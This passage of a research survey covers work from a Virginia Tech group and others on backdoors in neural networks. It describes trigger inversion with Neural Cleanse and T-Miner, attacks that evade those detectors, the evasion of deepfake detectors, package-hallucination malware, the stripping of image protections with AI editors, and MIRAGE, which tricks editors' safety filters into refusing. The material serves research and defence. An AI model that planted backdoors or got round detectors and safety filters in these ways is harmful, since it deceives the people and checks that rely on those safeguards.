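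Suppose an invented model has five labels, with mask sizes of 100, 98, 105, 102 and 20. The median is 100, so the distances from it are 0, 2, 5, 2 and 80. The median distance is 2, which scales to about 2.97. The last label has an index of 80 ÷ 2.97, or about 27, so the method flags it. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same label would score slightly below 2 and would not be flagged, because its extreme value distorts both.

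The researchers tested six infected models that recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. They had infected four themselves, by adding a white square to some training images and changing the labels, and the other two came from the inventors of a different attack. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. In four of the six, Neural Cleanse flagged only the infected label. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 uninfected labels.

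The most effective repair, which the team called unlearning, was to take a sample of training images, add the reconstructed patch to a fifth of them, keep the correct labels and briefly retrain the model. The original trigger had worked at least 97% of the time in every model, and afterwards it worked at most 6.7% of the time. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The patch was essential for removing the four backdoors the team had built itself, which still worked more than 93% of the time after retraining on clean images alone.

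Wang and colleagues were open about the method's limits:

- **Large triggers.** In the traffic-sign model, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, on images of 32 by 32, no longer stood out.
- **Many infected labels.** Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual.
- **Several triggers for one label.** Each run found only one of them, though three rounds of detection and repair dealt with nine.
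- **Partial backdoors.** If a trigger affects only some kinds of image, the method has to check every pair of labels, which takes far longer. The team tried this on a single pair.

They had also tested only image models, and expected attackers to find other countermeasures.

Attacks that evade Neural Cleanse soon followed. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) described how an attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse can run its search during training and teach the model to answer correctly on the patches the search finds. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) generated a different trigger for each image. Their backdoors worked more than 99% of the time, but a trigger made for one image usually failed on another, so there was no single small patch to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) noted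 that Neural Cleanse also misses some ordinary local triggers, because the patches it reconstructs are too large and scattered.

Researchers were still testing new attacks against Neural Cleanse in December 2024, when *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* reported that Neural Cleanse had failed to flag any of the infected labels. It is now more of a benchmark than a dependable defence, but it has been influential. Viswanath's Virginia Tech homepage notes that it is in a ranking of the top 100 security papers from 1980 to 2025.

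### T-Miner and backdoors in text

Neural Cleanse does not transfer directly to text. It can change a pixel slightly and check whether the model's answer moves in the right direction, but there are no intermediate values between two words. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021), a study from Viswanath's group at Virginia Tech, addresses this problem for models that sort text into categories. In one example, inserting the word "screenplay" into a scathing film review made an infected model rate it as positive with 95% confidence.

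T-Miner trains a second neural network, a generator, to rewrite text so that the suspect model changes its answer. The generator practises on nonsense made of random words from the model's vocabulary, so the defender needs no real examples, which Neural Cleanse does require. During training, it gives the suspect model probabilities for many possible words instead of one definite word, and this restores the gradual feedback that the search needs. Its training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

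L = λ_R·L_R + λ_c·L_c + λ_div·L_div

L_R is high when the rewritten text differs greatly from the original, and L_c is high when the suspect model does not produce the desired output. L_div is high when the generator adds different words to different texts. This last term matters because a trigger is a phrase that works in any text. Without L_div, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 infected models.

Even a clean model often has a few phrases that change its answer on almost any text, so finding one does not prove a backdoor exists. T-Miner keeps the phrases that change the suspect model's answer on at least 60% of nonsense texts, then examines the values they produce in the model's last hidden layer. It reports a backdoor if any phrase's values lie far from the rest.

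The researchers evaluated T-Miner on 1,100 models, covering three designs and five tasks, including hate speech and fake news detection. In the main test, it flagged all 240 infected models and wrongly flagged three of the 240 clean ones. The paper gives its accuracy as 98.75%, which is the share of clean models it correctly identified. Its accuracy over all 480 models was 99.4%. It usually recovered only part of a longer trigger, but that was enough to detect the backdoor.

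All three false alarms came from models that classified restaurant reviews. Phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal" caused the alarms, though nobody had planted them. "Delicious" appeared in a fifth of the positive training reviews, so the models had learned to rely on it much as an infected model relies on its trigger.

The team also tried to defeat their own method. Splitting a trigger across a sentence or planting ten triggers at once did not help the attacker, but T-Miner missed 25 of 150 models whose triggers were built from very common words. In 63 of the 125 it caught, it had flagged some other phrase instead of the trigger words, so those detections were partly luck. Azizi and colleagues suggested checking the most common words separately. They assumed that triggers would be no longer than about four words and would work more than 90% of the time.

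### Backdoor detection since then

The largest test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compared two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to the trigger, as Neural Cleanse and T-Miner do. It needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as the models grew. But individual detectors needed a lot of reworking to move from images to text.

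Removing backdoors has gone less well. Reese and colleagues concluded that repairs can weaken a backdoor but that a defender cannot be sure the model is clean. They also found that many models develop "natural" trojans from shortcuts in their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these too. T-Miner's false alarms over restaurant reviews look like early examples of natural trojans.

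Detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label, and T-Miner looks for a short phrase that changes a classifier's answer. A chatbot has no short list of labels to check, and its trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues judged the traditional detection methods obsolete for such models and too computationally demanding to run.

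## Research at Virginia Tech on synthetic media and generative models

In 2023 Viswanath said that language models had brought the largest change in online threats of his career. His Virginia Tech group had begun studying the output of generative models in 2020 with NoiseScope, a detector for deepfake images, and Jekyll, an attack on medical images. The group next studied whether deepfake detectors work on material from outside research laboratories.

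### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

In *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested seven detectors on face-swap videos that internet users had posted. In early 2020 they collected 1,869 of these from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, and they added a similar number of real videos. The best detector reached an F-score of 77%, and the others scored between 66% and 76%. A program that labelled every video fake would have scored 67%, and one of the seven detectors labelled almost every video fake. The researchers also used the best cut-off for each detector, which raised the scores.

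The detectors had mostly been trained on short clips of a single face, swapped in every frame. About a quarter of the online videos showed more than one face, and some consisted mainly of unaltered footage. Many were also made with the tool DeepFaceLab, which was not used for any of the research datasets. The detector that won Facebook's detection contest did somewhat better, with an F-score of 81%, but 29% of the videos it flagged were real.

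Pu, Sarwar and colleagues did the same for writing in *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022), which appeared at a security conference in 2023. They bought about 1,000 articles from each of three services that sell machine-written text to website owners. They also collected 887 comments by a bot that used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to talk to Reddit users for a week. They gathered all this text between November 2020 and April 2021.

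The team compared six detectors. The two versions of GLTR measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. BERT-Defense, RoBERTa-Defense and GROVER learn from examples what machine-written text looks like. FAST does too, but it also tracks the people, places and things in a text across sentences to find inconsistencies. The team left out the detector that Yao and colleagues built for restaurant reviews, which scored only 68% in a preliminary test on newer machine-written text.

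The F-scores, in per cent, were:

| Detector | Original test data | AI-Writer (news) | ArticleForge (news) | Kafkai (marketing and security) | Reddit bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR with GPT-2 | 98.5 | 1.6 | 44.1 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| BERT-Defense | 88.8 | 28.8 | 19.7 | 65.9 | 14.1 |
| GLTR with BERT | 79.6 | 64.8 | 85.6 | 41.4 | 83.4 |
| GROVER | 87.1 | 87.6 | 76.9 | – | – |
| FAST | 87.0 | 94.9 | 88.5 | – | – |
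| RoBERTa-Defense | 86.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | – | – |

Performance dropped sharply for all three general-purpose detectors at the top, although GLTR with BERT improved on two of the four collections. The other three held up well, but their task was easier because they were trained on news and the researchers tested them only on news.

Retraining BERT-Defense on ten machine-written and ten human comments from Reddit raised its score on the bot's comments from 14.1% to 71.5%, and retraining on 100 of each raised it to 95.2%. A defender still has to find those examples first, and find new ones whenever the generators change.

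The researchers then tested the detectors against adaptive attacks. In one, the generator chose less likely words more often, which requires only a change of settings. The share of machine-written text that GLTR with GPT-2 caught fell by 97.6%, while FAST's share fell by at most 9.7%. An automatic measure of writing quality changed little. In another attack, a program replaced up to ten predictable words in an article with less predictable synonyms, without using the detector's output. It got 91% of previously caught articles past GLTR with GPT-2 and about a quarter past FAST. BERT-Defense missed only 1%, although it had done badly on the online text, so a detector that resists tampering can still fail on unfamiliar writing.

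Pu and colleagues removed most of FAST's parts to find out why it was more robust. A version that kept only its language model and its map of people, places and things performed about as well as the original. When the generator's settings changed, the performance of the language model alone dropped more than twice as much. They concluded that features based on meaning are harder to evade than features based on word choice.

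That conclusion may no longer hold, because FAST relied on generators making mistakes about who or what they were describing, and newer models probably make fewer of them. The scores do not measure how well detectors work on text or video from 2026 models. By 2025 researchers were also embedding hidden watermarks in images during generation, so that a detector would not have to look for mistakes. The group's 2026 study of image protection found that ordinary AI tools can also remove many of these watermarks.

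Two of the text services told the researchers that they had adapted existing models, including GPT-2, which anyone can download. Viswanath said in 2023 that releasing open models depends on trusting the people who use them.

### Risks to people who use language models

Language models can also harm people who use them in good faith. In 2023, Weeks and colleagues showed that attackers could make chatbots toxic despite existing filters. Several of the same researchers then developed Optimus (2026), a framework for limiting toxicity while developers fine-tune a conversational model. Viswanath's Virginia Tech homepage lists the paper for a June 2026 security conference.

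Package hallucination can lead programmers to install malware. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, the installation normally fails. But anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker can put many coding questions to a model, note which nonexistent packages it recommends and publish malware under one of those names. The next programmer who follows the same recommendation then installs the malware, which can start running during installation.

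The programmer Simon Willison described a trial of this idea in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Bar Lanyado had published a harmless package under a made-up name that models repeatedly generated, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how common the problem was. Spracklen, at the University of Texas at San Antonio, led the study. The team generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, testing 14 in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. Half the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

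It is hard to tell from code alone which packages it needs, and only 7% of the output contained an installation command, so the researchers also asked each model to list the packages for its code and for the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry on 10 January 2024. The results therefore include names that a model gave only when asked for a list, and they miss any invented name that an attacker had already registered.

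The models recommended 2.23 million packages in total, of which 19.7% did not exist. There were 205,474 distinct invented names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, recommended nonexistent packages at an average rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

To exploit an invented package name, an attacker needs models to repeat it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Most names (81%) came from only one model, so an attacker would have to target the users of a particular model. Few were misspellings, since only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package.

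Checking a model's recommendations against the registry does not solve the problem, because a name passes the check as soon as an attacker registers it. Spracklen and colleagues instead tried to stop two open models from inventing names at all. They gave the models relevant package names along with each prompt (retrieval), had them check their own answers, or fine-tuned them on answers that contained only real packages. The share of invented packages changed as follows:

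| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking did little for CodeLlama because it tended to classify almost any package as valid. Fine-tuning worked best, but it reduced the share of problems DeepSeek solved in a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Programmers would be unlikely to accept that drop, so retrieval was the more practical method at the time.

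Some models were still generating code that referred to nonexistent packages in 2026. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, which retrieval cut to 11.5%. Counting modules that come with Python as hallucinations would have raised the 24.7% rate to 32.3%, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable. The eight models included some with as few as 1.3 billion parameters, and their results are a poor guide to the leading coding systems. In Spracklen's data, the models that wrote the best code also hallucinated the fewest packages, which suggests that the leading models of 2026 hallucinate packages less often.

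*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports similar findings. Five newer models used 403 different Python modules in their answers, and 47 of these did not exist. The attack would be harder with these models because they tended to make isolated mistakes instead of repeating the same invented name. Other researchers have studied the question in Rust (*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, 2026) and tried to block invented names while the model is writing (*PackMonitor*, 2026). If such a blocker relies on an up-to-date list of registered packages, it will still let through a name that an attacker has registered.

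### Removing the protection from images

People add faint changes, called protective perturbations, to their photographs or artwork to guard them against AI, but they cannot update copies that others have already downloaded.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) showed that removing this protection no longer takes special software. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and four open models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

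The open models first compress a picture into a shorter description that keeps its most visible features. This compression may discard some of the protection. The models then add random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt and by what they have learned about clean images. Adding more noise destroys more of the protection but also changes the picture more.

The study covered six protection schemes in eight cases. Four cases tested a scheme directly, and the other four compared the method with specialised attacks.

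| Scheme and purpose | What the researchers measured | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that matched the right person | 0% | 77.8% |
| PRC, a watermark for AI-generated images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| VINE, a watermark for existing images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |
| SIREN, for tracing images used to train a model | Generated images traced | 100% | 1.6% |
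| Mist, against copying an artist's style | Generated images with Van Gogh among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| Tree-Ring, a watermark for AI-generated images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% |

The attack was much weaker against VINE and Tree-Ring than against the others. VINE hides its watermark in the broad, gradual variations of an image, which editing tends to preserve. But the watermark sits mostly near the edges, and cropping 0.7% of the picture reduced detection to 6.6%. A specialised attack that also cropped the image worked better against Tree-Ring than GPT-4o did.

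The results for UnGANable and Mist also need qualification. UnGANable was already fragile, since blurring the pictures defeated it 63% of the time. The researchers also reported results for the best of eight prompts, and the average success rate against UnGANable across all eight was 69%. The Van Gogh test used only 19 protected paintings, and Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for just 4.1% of the images generated after the attack. The specialised attack in that comparison did worse, with Van Gogh as the first guess for 0.7% of images and among the top three guesses for 48.2%.

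Hönig and colleagues had reached a similar result for art protections in 2025. Their method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture, then runs it through a model that enlarges images. In a user study on Mist, Pleimling's team compared their own approach with Noisy Upscaling and LightShed, an attack that learns from pairs of protected and unprotected pictures.

For the user study, the researchers protected 100 photographs of cats with Mist and tried each method of removing the protection. They then trained an image generator on the results, five photographs at a time. Participants saw pairs of the generated cats and chose the better one on measures such as noise, detail and realism. Fifteen people compared images from the various methods with images from a generator trained on unprotected photographs. Another six compared GPT-4o directly with the two specialised attacks.

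Participants judged cat images from the GPT-4o attack more convincing than those from the other attacks in 87% to 100% of pairs, and less noisy in every pair. In more than 80% of pairs, they also preferred the GPT-4o images to those made from unprotected photographs. GPT-4o had apparently improved the pictures as well as cleaning them.

The study is weaker evidence about Mist itself. Participants showed no significant preference between cats from unprotected photographs and cats from photographs with Mist still in place. Either Mist had little effect in this test, or there were too few comparisons to detect it. Cats are also an indirect test of a tool for protecting an artist's style.

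Pleimling and colleagues tried to strengthen two of the schemes by running the denoiser while creating the protection, so that the protection could adapt to it. With UnGANable, only 17% of the 17 test images stayed protected after the attack. With SIREN, the attack still reduced detection from 99% to zero. In both cases the search for a better perturbation stalled. This rules out the most obvious repair, though the experiments were too limited to show that no protection could work. The researchers thought VINE's approach was worth pursuing if its designers could keep the watermark away from the edges.

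Viswanath said in 2026 that no guaranteed protection exists for images posted online. On its project website, *Are Existing Image Protections Already Obsolete?*, the group advises people not to rely on invisible perturbations alone.

A few months later, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, reported a protection that works against commercial editors. It targets the company's safety filter rather than the editing model, causing the filter to misclassify a harmless photograph as forbidden content, usually sexually explicit material, so that the service refuses any request to edit it.

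The company's filter is secret, so MIRAGE uses a set of public image-recognition models in its place. It looks for the small change δ to a photograph x that gives the largest value of

φ₁(x + δ, T) + φ₂(x + δ, T) + … + φₙ(x + δ, T)

Here T is a collection of forbidden images and descriptions, and each φ is the average similarity between the altered photograph and that collection, as measured by one of the n public models. In the main tests, no colour value could change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's editors each refused to edit more than 88% of the protected images. Earlier protections had almost no effect on these editors.

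Nasery's team also adapted the Virginia Tech attack, using an open model to denoise each picture before sending it to a commercial editor. OpenAI's refusal rate fell to about 56%. Another attack used public models to push the photograph away from the forbidden content. It cut the refusal rates of Google's and xAI's editors to 12.5% but also damaged the pictures. MIRAGE therefore makes misuse harder without preventing it, and an attacker who edits the picture with an open model bypasses the company's filter entirely. Companies can also change their filters without notice, and MIRAGE's success rate against xAI's editor fluctuated significantly within June 2026.
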